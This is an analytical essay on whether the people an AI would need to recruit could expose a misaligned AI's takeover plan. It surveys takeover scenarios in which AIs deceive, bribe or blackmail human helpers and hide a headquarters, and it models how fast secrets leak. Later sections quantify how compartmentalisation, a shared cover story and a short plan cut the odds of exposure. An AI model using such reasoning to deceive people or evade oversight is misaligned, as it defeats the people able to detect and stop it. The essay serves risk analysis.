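# Human intermediaries as tripwires against AI-directed schemes

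## What the argument says and what it needs

An AI system is software. It can write messages, place orders, operate other programs and control machines that someone has connected it to, but it cannot by itself carry a crate into a building or sign a lease. Some researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI describe how a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might seize control from humanity or kill very large numbers of people. In many of these descriptions, people do part of the work. Those people could also be a safeguard, because someone the system approaches may refuse, call the police or mention the strange request to a friend.

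A human intermediary, or helper, is a person who carries out part of a plan that an AI system directs. A tripwire is a point at which someone able to stop a plan may discover it. If helpers are good tripwires, an AI without a body is much less dangerous than we would expect from its intelligence alone.

An AI might need people for physical work, such as unloading equipment, running a laboratory bench or repairing a cable, though robots could do some of this. It might also need people for their legal identity, because a robot cannot own a building, and banks and landlords want a customer whom they can identify and, if necessary, sue. Finally, many useful places, such as laboratories and military bases, admit only their own staff, so a planner on the outside needs somebody on the inside.

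In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls the lack of a body the best possible counterargument to the fear that a large population of very capable AI systems could take over the world. He answers that such systems could commandeer existing robots or build new ones, and that people already do plenty of things for others they have never met. The second point is true and suggests that a distant planner could find workers. It is weaker evidence that those workers would keep quiet once something looked wrong, because most remote work is lawful and gives nobody anything to report.

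Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, treats human help as something an AI would need in order to cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he reports his team's conclusion that an AI could succeed only if it had four things: the objective itself, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and the ability to carry on after society had collapsed. The team looked only at complete extinction, which is harder to achieve than a takeover or a catastrophe that leaves survivors, so a lesser plan might need less help and a shorter period of concealment.

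### The argument and its premises

The reasoning starts from human attackers. Someone who wants to overthrow a government needs officers to pass on orders and soldiers to obey them. A person with a smaller plan may still need a supplier or a driver. Any of these people can go to the authorities, and a planner who knows this has a reason to keep the plan small or give it up. *AI-enabled coups*, a post that introduces a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, compares such coups with a takeover by AI itself and finds the two quite similar. In both cases, it matters a great deal whether the plan still depends on many people's cooperation.

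Applied to a misaligned AI, the tripwire argument runs roughly as follows.

Premise 1: A plan that would cause a catastrophe needs human helpers, and probably many of them.

Premise 2: Each helper has a real chance of exposing the plan, which means that information about it reaches an outsider who could act.

Premise 3: These chances accumulate, because the helpers do not all stay silent for the same reason or under the same control.

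Premise 4: Exposure usually leads to disruption, which means that somebody actually stops the plan.

Conclusion: A plan that needs many helpers will probably fail, and an AI able to foresee this has a reason not to try.

Working out how steeply the risk rises with the number of helpers requires an explicit model. But even without one, a reader can reject the conclusion by denying different premises. They might think that the plan needs only one or two people, that helpers rarely notice anything, or that the authorities would hear about the plan and do nothing useful.

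The comparison with human plotters is also inexact. Human conspiracies recruit people for expertise, such as in chemistry or finance, as well as for labor. An AI could do the expert work itself, without the accomplices who often know the most about a plot and so could reveal the most. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. If the copies are loyal to one another, as Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument, none of the conspiracy's planners would be a potential informer.

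In other ways the AI is worse off than a human plotter. A human can do some of the physical work alone and can recruit relatives and old friends, who have reasons to keep quiet that strangers don't. An AI would generally have to start with strangers, or with people who know it only through a screen.

### From suspicion to a stopped plan

Discussions of this topic tend not to distinguish four things a helper might do: refuse the task, come to suspect that it serves some serious harm, report it to someone who could act on the information, or accidentally leak the plan, for instance by complaining about a strange employer. A person can do any of these without the others. For example, people sometimes refuse jobs because the pay is bad, or finish the work despite grave suspicions.

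People who refuse to help with a scheme can still act as tripwires, but only if some of them report it. An unreported refusal only delays the planner, who can ask someone else. If four out of five people turn down a certain job, the planner will have to approach five people on average to fill it. If one in fifty of those who refuse also tells the police about the offer, the chance of at least one report before the job is filled is about 7 percent.

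For a person who does take the job, the chance that reporting stops the plan is a product of separate steps:

P(plan stopped through one helper) = P(suspects) × P(reports, given suspicion) × P(authorities act in time, given a report)

In an invented case, an AI hires a technician to install equipment in a rented building. The technician has a 0.3 chance of coming to suspect serious harm, a suspicious technician has a 0.2 chance of reporting it, and the authorities have a 0.5 chance of responding to a report in time. Of a hundred such technicians, each in a separate plot, thirty would become suspicious, six would report and three would end the plot, so the chance of disruption is 0.03. The per-helper exposure probability, written p, is 0.06 over the whole course of the plan, counting only reports, and half of those exposures lead to disruption.

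Changing the numbers shows where the protection comes from. If every suspicious technician made a report, the result would rise from 3 percent to 15 percent. If the authorities always acted in time but reporting stayed the same, it would be 6 percent. If the task looked so ordinary that only one technician in twenty suspected anything, the result would fall to half a percent, and a better reporting hotline could do little to raise it because most technicians would have no reason to call.

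The steps probably also depend on each other, which a single multiplication doesn't capture. A technician who has seen an incriminating document is more likely to report it than one with a vague bad feeling, and the police are more likely to act on the report. An average over vague and well-founded suspicions may therefore describe neither well.

Leakage can stop a plan even if the helper suspects nothing. For example, the technician might describe the job at dinner, and someone at the table might find it alarming and call the authorities. If this happened in one case out of a hundred, independently of the technician's own suspicions, and the authorities again acted in time in half of the cases, the total chance of stopping the plan would rise from 3 percent to about 3.5 percent.

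Whether a helper exposes a plan depends largely on what the helper knows. Witting helpers know the plan's harmful purpose, so they could report it without first having to become suspicious. But a planner would not choose them at random, and they may share the goal, be afraid, or have committed crimes they would have to confess. Unwitting helpers, who don't know the purpose, have none of these reasons for silence but may have nothing to report. Compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that each participant knows only a part of it, aims to keep helpers unwitting. It makes each helper less likely to become suspicious, though it can also involve more people, any of whom might be puzzled by the part they see.

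In some intermediate cases, a helper is sure that the work is illegal but takes it for ordinary fraud. The helper then has a reason to avoid the police and doesn't see why this case is different.

### Fodor, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky on human helpers

James Fodor argued in 2022 that takeover scenarios pass too quickly over how an AI would manage people. Writers tend to define an advanced AI as a skilled manipulator, he said, without explaining how it would acquire the skill. He thinks Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler won large followings mainly through presence, oratory and a record of personal success, and he doubts that a system communicating by text or video could inspire the same conviction. The AI could use a human front man, but would then depend on him to keep everyone else loyal. It could resort to bribes and threats, but Fodor thinks these are a poor substitute. Governments can also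 freeze the money that pays for the bribes, and they could blockade any territory the AI held.

Fodor's other objection is that the scenarios leave out the practical difficulties of making new weapons. This work requires precision manufacturing, special materials, repeated testing and know-how that people gain only by doing the job. The F-35 fighter, for example, took about fifteen years to get from initial design to production at scale. Fodor expects that even a very capable AI would need years to build the exotic factories in some scenarios, and that building them in secret would be harder still because of all the equipment and skilled people involved. He does not call these problems insuperable.

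One published reply to Fodor on loyalty cites the many people in history who held no title but whom office-holders obeyed. According to the reply, an AI might not even need to hide if it were charismatic enough to lead a group of people like Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that his company's chatbot was sentient. AI systems would also learn the missing social skills by reading the internet and talking with millions of people, according to the reply.

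Developers have since built their systems in broadly this way, so Fodor's doubt about where the skill would come from is now much less convincing. His doubt about loyalty remains more plausible. Even according to the reply, office-holders sometimes stop listening to the power behind the throne, which then loses its power. One engineer's attachment to a chatbot, however sincere, is also weak evidence that hundreds of people would keep a dangerous secret for it.

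The same reply argued that enough intelligence can replace much of the experimentation needed to build new technology, just as a practised player finishes a video game far faster than a merely good one. It estimated that getting from human-level AI to swarms of tiny robots would take between a day and five years. According to another reply, Fodor overstated the obstacles to faster science but was right that developing major new technologies in secret would be difficult. The difficulty of secrecy matters most for helpers, because a project that is hard to hide gives each of them more to notice.

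Karnofsky thinks AIs could recruit human allies without superhuman charm. In his scenario, a great many AIs with roughly human abilities win allies by whatever works, including deception, blackmail, and an honest promise that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will then treat their friends better. The AIs give these allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money. In return, the allies rent servers and buy property where the AIs set up a headquarters that is safe from shutdown. Because a human would officially own the site, Karnofsky expects the authorities to find it very hard to detect the danger and respond to it.

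The owner of such a property is a helper who has to stay silent for as long as the headquarters exists, and Karnofsky says little about how that silence would last beyond listing inducements. He puts more weight on what happens after exposure. People might see that the AIs were gathering resources and behaving badly, he writes, while the full scale of the threat stayed ambiguous. By then the headquarters might have enough allies and destructive potential that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Warning signs also precede civil wars and do not always prevent them. This scenario directly challenges the premise that exposure leads to disruption, and it lowers the 0.5 in the technician's case. Karnofsky describes the details as speculative.

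Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for some two decades, describes a scheme that needs much less from people, with no army to inspire or landlord to keep quiet. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) offers it as a lower bound on what a sufficiently powerful system could do. The AI orders biological materials over the internet, then bribes or persuades one person who has "no idea they're dealing with an AGI" (an artificial general intelligence) to carry out a simple laboratory step. The product of that step builds further machinery, after which the system needs no human labor.

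If the sketch is right, the tripwire argument has almost no force, because one unwitting helper does one short task and the chance of suspicion may be close to zero. The sketch also involves staff at the firms that fill the orders, who could query one, but this adds only a few more people. The sketch's weak point is the technology. Fodor would reply that nobody knows how to design such machinery, that finding out would take years of laboratory work, and that the laboratories would have people in them. He and Yudkowsky disagree much less about human nature than about how many people a catastrophic plan requires.

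The premise that an AI needs human helpers also depends on when the plan takes place. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, considers a later world in which AI systems already design and run the factories, warehouses and data centres, and would do the fighting in a war. Christiano regards this as the most likely setting for a catastrophe. An AI in that world doesn't have to recruit a technician to install anything, because companies and governments have handed over the work openly and for ordinary commercial reasons. The premise then has much less support.

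In Christiano's scenario, AI systems also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, and even normal law enforcement, because events are too fast and complicated for people to follow. If a single system misbehaved, the others would still oppose it or alert a human. This protection fails if many systems share the same fault and misbehave at the same time, each expecting the rest to join in. Christiano puts the chance of outcomes like this in the tens of percent and calls his conclusions somewhat speculative.

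## Models of how exposure grows with numbers and time

The tripwire argument relies on many small chances of exposure adding up to a large one. They add up faster when the plan has more helpers or when each helper is more likely to expose it.

Suppose that a plan has N helpers, and that each has the same chance p of exposing it over its whole course. A single helper keeps the secret with probability 1 − p. If the helpers are independent, meaning that what one does tells us nothing about what the others will do, two of them both keep it with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all N keep it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one exposes the plan is therefore

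P(exposure) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each helper has a 1 percent chance, p, of exposing the scheme, the chance of exposure is about 10 percent with 10 helpers, 50 percent with 69 and 95 percent with 299. If p is 0.1 percent, it takes 100 helpers to reach about 10 percent and 693 to reach 50 percent. While p is small, the chance of exposure depends almost entirely on p times the number of helpers, so a tenfold fall in p offsets a tenfold rise in the number of helpers.

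Each extra helper adds less risk of exposure than the one before. If each helper has a 1 percent chance of exposing the scheme, the first ten add almost ten percentage points to the total risk, but ten more on top of 299 add less than half a point.

The technician in the earlier example had a 6 percent chance of exposing the plan and a 3 percent chance of getting it stopped. The plan would more likely than not be exposed if it involved 12 such technicians, and stopped if it involved 23.

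### Grimes's model of leaks over time

Using the formula requires an estimate of p. The best-known attempt to estimate it from history is David Robert Grimes's *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), which tests popular conspiracy theories, such as the belief that NASA faked the moon landings. Grimes defines p as the chance that one conspirator leaks the secret in one year. He assumes that conspirators generally try to keep quiet, that leaks happen independently, and that any single leak, deliberate or accidental, ends the conspiracy.

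He first combines the individual chances into a failure rate for the group:

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

He then treats leaks as a Poisson process, the standard model for events that happen at random but at a steady average rate. In such a process, the chance that nothing happens in t years is exp(−φt). The chance that the conspiracy has failed by then is

L(t) = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

Grimes estimated p from three real conspiracies. The first was PRISM, which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 as a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service tracked syphilis in Black men without giving them penicillin. Peter Buxtun exposed it in 1972. The third was the use of unsound methods at the FBI's forensic laboratory, which Frederic Whitehurst complained about for years before he made it public.

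Grimes assumed that the chance of failure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out. Setting L to one half gives φ = ln 2 / t, and solving for p gives its lower bound. For the FBI laboratory, the result is 0.116 failures a year among 500 people, or about one fatal leak a year for every 4,000 people.

| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Lowest p, per person per year |
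|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

Much here depends on the assumption about one half. A conspiracy can be exposed by bad luck while its chance of failure is still low, and we can't tell from a single date of exposure whether that happened.

Grimes used the lowest of the three values, about four in a million, to be generous to the conspirators. At that rate, a group of about 2,500 people (his text and table differ slightly) can keep its chance of exposure below 5 percent for five years, and a group of 1,257 can do so for ten. He concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable.

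His own numbers don't really support the word "quickly". At a rate of four in a million, a group of 1,000 would take about 170 years to reach an even chance of exposure. At the FBI laboratory's rate, it would take just over three years. The largest group that could keep its chance of exposure below 5 percent for ten years would have 1,257 members at the first rate and 21 at the second. Two of the three cases therefore imply opposite answers about whether an AI could safely use 200 helpers.

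The formula also oddly caps the average at one failure a year, however large the group, because Grimes calculates φ as a probability, which can't be greater than 1, and then uses it as a yearly rate. As a result, no group can reach a 95 percent chance of exposure in less than about three years. This is why he gets 3.68 years for a moon-landing hoax with 411,000 participants and 3.17 years for a hidden cancer cure with 714,000.

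The ceiling is an artifact of measuring time in years. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses weeks instead, and its group of about 887,000 drug-company staff reaches a 95 percent chance of exposure in only 45 weeks. In the weekly version, the earlier group of 714,000 people takes about 56 weeks instead of more than three years. The expression 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt), with p still a yearly chance, avoids the problem because it gives the same answer in any unit of time. The difference is slight for a few hundred people but large for the very large conspiracies that Grimes tested.

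### Changing numbers and short plans

Grimes also modelled secrets about a single past event, where nobody new has to join and the people who know gradually die. He mistakenly put the number of people still alive at time t into a formula that is valid only if that number never changes. In one example, 5,000 people share a secret and their number halves every ten years. Under his formula, the chance that the secret was out peaked at 12 percent after 14 years and then fell.

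It can't go down, because a secret that has come out stays out. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader's comment on the journal's website, pointed this out within days. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced φt with an integral, which adds up the risk from every moment along the way:

L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds)

In the example, the corrected curve climbs towards roughly 30 percent and levels off. The correction doesn't change the results for groups of constant size. For a single event whose conspirators are 40 years old on average, the corrected chance of exposure within ten years passes 5 percent at about 1,328 people, compared with around 650 in the original text. The corrected form also describes an AI's plan better, since helpers would come and go, and someone who finished a job months ago can still talk about it.

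Speed affects the risk much more than the correction does. At the FBI laboratory's rate, 1,000 people have a failure rate of about 22 percent a year. Under Grimes's formula, this gives a 19.5 percent chance of exposure within a year but only 1.8 percent within a month. An AI that could finish its work in weeks would therefore avoid most of the risk that a slow human conspiracy faces.

This calculation spreads the risk evenly over time, which probably understates the risk of a short plan. People may be most likely to object or call the police when they first hear what the job involves, and a short plan has as many of these first conversations as a long one. If half of the year's risk came from those conversations, the chance of exposure in a one-month plan would be about 11 percent, not 1.8 percent. A plan that involves construction or shipping may also be impossible to finish in a month.

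### What three exposed cases can show

Researchers can study only the conspiracies that have been exposed, however many others remain secret. The philosopher David Coady argues that we therefore have no reason to believe that conspiracies usually come out. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes this a central objection to Grimes's estimates. We can't calculate the share of conspiracies that fail without knowing how many were never exposed.

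A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a hundred groups of 500 people each have a secret, and that ten of the secrets come out after six years. A researcher who knows only about those ten and uses Grimes's method will estimate p at 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ for each. But only one group in ten was exposed within six years, which implies a p about seven times lower. Economists have tried to estimate how many price-fixing cartels go undetected, but nobody has done the same for secret plots in general.

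Grimes grants that this problem may have made his p too high, but replies that his other choices more than make up for it. He included people who knew nothing, which divides the leaks among too many people and makes p too low. For PRISM he counted the entire staff of the NSA, and for Tuskegee the present-day officers of the whole Public Health Service. For the FBI he used the modern forensic staff, although only 28 analysts worked on the hair comparisons at the centre of the scandal.

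*The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) suggests that only hundreds or even tens of people could have known about PRISM. If 300 people knew, p was a hundred times higher than Grimes's figure. Robbins also thinks that figure is absurd, because gossip is too common for people to leak secrets so rarely.

The two errors push p in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. For them to cancel when the overcount is hundredfold, only about one in 145 comparable conspiracies could have come out within six years. That is low, though perhaps not absurd for an intelligence agency. Grimes may well be right that his p is too low for people who know a secret, but he can't establish this from his data. He also mentions that even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly, but Watergate is another exposed case, so it can't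 be used to estimate how many conspiracies stayed secret.

Chris Bauch, the journal editor who handled the paper, defended it in the discussion nmrqip had started, saying that three estimates of p were better than none. The economist Richard Tol answered that three observations were too few to support any conclusion. Robbins adds that all three come from the United States and that none involves a group of ten or twenty people, the size that matters most if an AI needs little help.

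Grimes's headcounts for the theories he wants to refute are also a problem. Dentith, in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, argues that overcounting the people in real conspiracies was charitable because it lowers p, but overcounting the people in alleged ones makes exposure look more likely. For the moon landings, Grimes counts everyone who worked for NASA at its peak. Dentith points out that a conspiracy can look big even if few of the people in it know its aim, and that some may not realise they are conspiring at all. Hagen thinks a few hundred people might have been in a position to reveal a moon hoax.

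Grimes returned to compartmentalisation in 2021, arguing that it can't protect a scientific fraud because scientists check one another's claims, so every expert in the field would have to be complicit. Hagen doubts that outsiders would reliably notice adjusted numbers in a result they expected and liked. Even if Grimes is right about science, his argument doesn't apply to a plan whose helpers publish nothing and whose work no other laboratory will try to repeat.

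Grimes also checked how much his results depended on his estimates by varying p over two orders of magnitude and the number of conspirators from 25,000 to a million. He found that a secret lasts long only if both p and the number of conspirators are small. A plan with fifty helpers is far below the range he tested.

Dentith also objects that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst each came across something that other people were doing, so their cases can't measure how often conspirators leak. Hagen thinks this goes slightly too far, since all three worked in or for the institutions concerned and were better placed than most people to find out. The objection helps the tripwire argument, because if uninvolved colleagues expose plots, N should include everyone close enough to notice something, such as the technician's supervisor or the landlord of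 the rented building.

Hagen's most confident criticism concerns Tuskegee. The study began in 1932, but Grimes counts from 1947, by which time penicillin was known to work, because he regards the study as ethical until then. Hagen rejects that judgement and says it is irrelevant anyway, since the question is how long people kept the secret. Using 40 years instead of 25 lowers the Tuskegee value of p from 4.2 to about 2.6 in a million.

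Hagen also says that a secret which survived for 40 years among 6,700 people proves the analysis invalid. This is too strong, because at the rate Grimes uses, a secret shared by that many people has about a one-in-three chance of lasting 40 years. The case does refute the claim that large conspiracies quickly become untenable. Hagen accepts that a larger conspiracy is more prone to exposure if everything else is equal, but says that it seldom is.

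### Leaks that changed nothing

Others revealed mass surveillance by the NSA before Snowden did. As Hagen recounts, the AT&T technician Mark Klein alleged in 2006 that his company was giving the agency access to vast amounts of data. Newspapers reported it and Congress got involved, but little came of it. Thomas Drake, an NSA employee, alerted Congress, turned to a reporter when the official channels failed, and then faced prosecution. His colleague Bill Binney also spoke out, and the authorities put heavy pressure on him to keep quiet. Hagen thinks Snowden succeeded because he brought proof.

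The other two cases are similar. Buxtun tried several times to expose the Tuskegee study before anyone took notice. A group that included Bill Jenkins, who worked for the Public Health Service, sent an editorial about it to two leading newspapers and got no response. Whitehurst lost his job after he went to the Department of Justice, and it took ten years for him to be vindicated.

These histories contradict the assumption that any single leak ends a conspiracy. Grimes dated each case from the leak that worked, so his p is closer to a rate of disruption than to a rate of talking. People who know secrets may talk much more often than his numbers suggest, with most leaks having no effect. If each helper has a 1 percent chance of exposing a plan but only one exposure in ten leads anyone to stop it, the number of helpers needed for an even chance of disruption rises from 69 to 693.

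Officials also have to tell true reports from false ones. Hagen mentions several people who made apparently incriminating statements about the assassination of President Kennedy. He doesn't vouch for any of them, and none overturned the official account. An official would have similar trouble judging a strange story about an AI hiring people for a secret project, unless the helper had kept the messages.

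Leaks may work better against an AI's plot than they did in Grimes's three cases. In each of those, the complaint went to, or concerned, a part of the government that had an interest in denying it. The police would have no such interest in protecting an unknown employer who was assembling dangerous equipment. But the problem would return in Karnofsky's scenario, in which the AIs have already gained powerful allies.

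Coady's second argument is that even if conspiracies usually came out in the end, it wouldn't follow that they usually fail, because many need only temporary and imperfect secrecy. Hagen's example is the propaganda in favour of the Iraq war, which some fairly mainstream sources later accepted as a real conspiracy, too late to make much difference. Timing matters especially for a catastrophe, because exposure even a day later would be useless. The relevant figure is the chance that a scheme is exposed early enough for somebody to intervene, which will always be lower than the chance that it is exposed eventually.

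### When helpers are not independent

Real helpers differ in how likely they are to expose a plan. If they still act independently, the chance that the plan stays secret is the product of their separate chances of keeping quiet, and differences between helpers change the result little as long as the average stays the same. If each of a hundred helpers has a 1 percent chance of exposing the plan, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. If ten of them have a 10 percent chance and the other ninety have none, it is 65 percent.

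Losing independence matters far more. Suppose all hundred helpers hear the same cover story, which is equally likely to convince everybody or to be weak. If it convinces everybody, each helper's chance of reporting, p, is zero. If it is weak, p is 2 percent. The average is still 1 percent, but the chance of exposure falls from 63 to 43 percent. With a thousand helpers, it would be about 50 percent instead of practically certain, and adding more helpers could not raise it further, because half of the time nobody has anything to report.

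In the extreme case, either all of the helpers talk or none do, so a hundred people give no more protection than one and the chance of exposure stays at 1 percent. This is the most serious weakness in the premise that the chances accumulate. An AI that directs every helper would be a common influence on all of them, and a skilful deception that works on one may work on most.

Correlation makes exposure less likely, but it makes any exposure that does happen more likely to disrupt the scheme. When a shared cover story fails, many people may come forward at about the same time, and the authorities will find ten matching reports harder to dismiss than one.

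People who know each other can also influence whether the others stay silent. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how reports of wrongdoing fail in Britain's National Health Service, in which colleagues may work together to conceal a report. This is risky for them, since the concealment may itself come out. One assumption in the model is that they are more likely to take that risk when a report is genuine than when it is malicious, because genuine reports tend to be credible and damaging. If that is right, colleagues may try hardest to conceal the most important warnings. Strangers whom an AI had hired separately couldn't conceal a report together, but they also couldn't share what they knew and discover that something was wrong.

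Compartmentalisation lowers p but may raise N. If it cut p from 1 percent to 0.1 percent while tripling the number of helpers from 100 to 300, the chance of exposure would fall from 63 to 26 percent. The planner would lose this advantage only if the number of helpers grew about tenfold. Leaks are also less useful, because an outsider who hears about one delivery does not learn its purpose.

Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, the liaison between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s. Prouty described how the agencies divided up their plans so that any one leak would do limited damage, and noted that some of the people involved were professional secret-keepers. An AI could divide up its plans in the same way, but it would have a harder time finding professional secret-keepers.

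### Secrecy against efficiency

So far we have treated the helpers as unconnected individuals, each with a chance of talking. But a covert organisation also has to get its members to cooperate, which usually requires them to know things about each other. In *How to Organize Crime*, Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008) study the resulting trade-off, in which sharing information widely builds trust inside a criminal organisation but makes it more vulnerable to the police.

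Criminals can't enforce an agreement in court, so they need some other hold over one another. An earlier version of *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) models one such hold. Ann gives Bob information about herself, such as her identity or incriminating evidence. Bob can now punish her if she stops cooperating, which makes her more reliable. But if the authorities catch Bob, they catch Ann as well, so the members' risks are no longer independent. Depending on how the authorities search, the best arrangement for the criminals may be a hierarchy, a set of small cells, or no sharing of information at all.

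The same tension arises for a leader who only wants to stay hidden, because a leader whom nobody can reach is safe but useless. *A game of hide and seek in networks* (2020) opens its analysis with the Minotaur of Greek myth, whose keepers couldn't seal him in the Labyrinth because he received a tribute of young Athenians every nine years. The best networks in the model balance the security of the hiding place against the need for people to get in and out.

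According to Nick Crossley's survey of research on terrorist and criminal networks, early academic work expected the wish to avoid detection to produce particular structures, but later studies found a good deal of variation. Members have to deal with accidents and existing relationships. When the Provisional IRA tried to organise itself into separate cells in the early 1970s, for example, it often failed because people in different cells already knew each other. Simulations have also moved away from a single pattern. In *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*, Manzi and Calderoni (2026) find that drug-trafficking groups with different strategies differ in how well they withstand arrests.

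An AI would face a weaker form of this trade-off than a gang does. In these models, secrecy hampers a group in large part because its members need to trust and coordinate with one another. An AI could keep the whole plan in its own memory and deal with each helper separately, so no helper would need to know that the others existed. A helper who was arrested could then tell police little about the others.

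The drawback is that the AI would become a hub, with every instruction and payment leading back to it. Crossley notes that hubs tend to be visible, and that every exchange in a covert network carries some risk of attracting attention. Workers who can't talk to each other also can't sort out a missing part or a locked door among themselves, so they have to message the AI about each small problem. A human gang leader could send a trusted deputy to deal with it in person.

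## How often plots, cartels and frauds are exposed, and by whom

Grimes estimated p from only three conspiracies. Terrorism researchers have records of hundreds, including many plots that never led to an attack, because a foiled plot often ends in a public trial. Economists have similar records of price-fixing cartels, and fraud examiners have them for theft by employees. We can learn from these records who exposes secret schemes and, less reliably, whether schemes with more participants are easier to catch.

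### Who supplies the first clue

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) covers 86 terrorist plots against American targets from 1999 to 2009, nearly all aimed at killing people or wrecking critical infrastructure. The plotters carried out 18, and the authorities, often with help from the public, stopped the other 68, or about 80 percent.

For each foiled plot, the researchers looked for the first clue that reached the authorities. It came from members of the public in 20 cases (29 percent), from federal law enforcement in 20, from state or local police in 15, and from intelligence agencies in 13 (19 percent). The true share for intelligence agencies is probably higher, since they don't publicise every plot they stop.

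In 12 cases, a member of the public reported a specific plot. In another 12, a plotter asked for help from an undercover agent or informant he took for a sympathiser. Informants are unusually good tripwires because they know what to look for and whom to call. An AI that hired strangers could also run into an informant, but the police place informants in extremist circles because they expect plotters to recruit there, and they would find it harder to guess where an AI would look for workers. For an informant to report the offer, the job would also have to sound suspicious when the AI offered it.

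The police came across 12 more plots while investigating other crimes. In half the cases, the crime was one that often accompanies terrorism, such as robbery or counterfeiting. In the rest, it had no connection with terrorism, such as a traffic offence. Police could discover an AI-directed scheme in the same way if its human helpers committed such offences.

Strom and colleagues found that stockpiles of weapons or suspicious materials never provided the first clue, although searches often turned them up later. They leave the reason open. The finding weakens the hope that suppliers and landlords will raise the alarm, since they are among the people best placed to notice a stockpile.

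In 7 of the 18 plots that went ahead, the study's researchers also found an earlier clue that could have stopped the attack. Officials seem not to have pursued the clue properly in four of these cases, and in the other three the attacker was already under investigation or court supervision. For example, before a passenger tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, his father told State Department officials about his son's extremist views and recent disappearance. They opened a file, but it lacked the specific information needed to put him on the main watch list.

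Altogether, the authorities had a known clue to 75 plots and stopped 68 of them, or 91 percent. That is much higher than the 0.5 in the technician's case, and better than the reception Snowden's predecessors got. The figure is probably too high, because a tip that officials ignored usually goes unrecorded unless an attack follows and somebody investigates. The United States also has large organisations dedicated to finding terrorists, and a report about an AI's strange job offer might not reach anyone so well prepared.

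### Do larger groups fail more often?

Of the 35 plots by lone individuals, nearly 30 percent reached execution, compared with 16 percent of plots by groups. This is what the tripwire argument predicts, and people who model terrorism for insurers have expected a similar pattern. The modelling firm RMS estimated, according to ProgramBusiness, that a cell of three is twice as likely to fail as a lone terrorist, and that the authorities would foil a cell of ten up to 95 percent of the time. PropertyCasualty360's *Lone Wolf Attacks Pose Biggest Terror Threat for Western Societies Underwriters* (2011) puts the chance of stopping a plot with minimal contacts at perhaps one in four.

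These numbers roughly fit the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 25 percent, the formula gives 58 percent for three people and 94 percent for ten. But the numbers come from a model, and the modellers may have assumed that plotters act independently, so the fit isn't evidence that real plotters do.

A larger set of real plots gives the opposite result. START, a research consortium based at the University of Maryland, examined 504 plots in the United States between 1980 and 2015 in *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016). The data come from the American Terrorism Study, which draws on federal court cases. The researchers counted everyone who took part in the attack or its preparation, as well as the known preparatory acts, such as meetings and weapons purchases.

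| Feature of the plot | Plots with data | At least partly successful |
|---|---|---|
| One participant | 205 | 50% |
| Two or three participants | 132 | 61% |
| Four or more participants | 138 | 73% |
| 0–2 preparatory acts | 147 | 68% |
| 3–5 preparatory acts | 64 | 61% |
| 6–10 preparatory acts | 50 | 54% |
| More than 10 preparatory acts | 81 | 23.5% |

Plots succeeded more often when they involved more people and less often when they involved more preparation. If each participant had an independent 25 percent chance of getting the plot stopped, a group of four would succeed at most 32 percent of the time. In START's data, groups of four or more succeeded 73 percent of the time.

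The two studies most likely disagree because they include different crimes. Strom and colleagues left out more than 135 attacks on property by animal-rights and environmental groups, partly because the authorities had foiled none of them. START's data include 126 environmental plots, a quarter of the total. Most of these probably targeted only property, though the brief doesn't give a count. *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,433 extremist crimes in the United States from 1990 to 2021, and 92 percent of those linked to environmental and animal-rights extremism were property crimes. The police foiled only 14 percent of property crimes in that dataset, compared with 64 percent of plots to kill or injure at least four people.

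The environmental plots, a quarter of the sample, could produce START's result by themselves. Suppose that 80 of the 126 environmental plots involved four or more people, that 72 of those 80 succeeded, and that none of the 126 was the work of one person. Without the environmental plots, the larger groups would have succeeded in 29 of 58 cases, or 50 percent, the same rate as lone plotters. The brief doesn't break down group size by ideology, so we can't tell whether this is what happened.

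In the data of Jensen and colleagues, lone actors committed 38 percent of the crimes in 1990–2000 but 71 percent in 2011–2021. Over the same decades, the share of plots that achieved their goals fell from 48 to 25 percent, as property crimes became rarer and the FBI put far more people on counterterrorism. A comparison that pools these years therefore partly compares groups from an easier period with lone actors from a harder one. START also found that the share of lone actors had risen since the mid-1990s.

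The studies also define failure differently. START counts a plot as unsuccessful if the plotters cancel it or their device fails completely, whereas Strom and colleagues count the Christmas Day attempt as an executed attack even though the bomb failed to detonate. Lone plotters may be more likely to lose their nerve or build a bad bomb, so a group could have a higher success rate without being better at keeping a secret.

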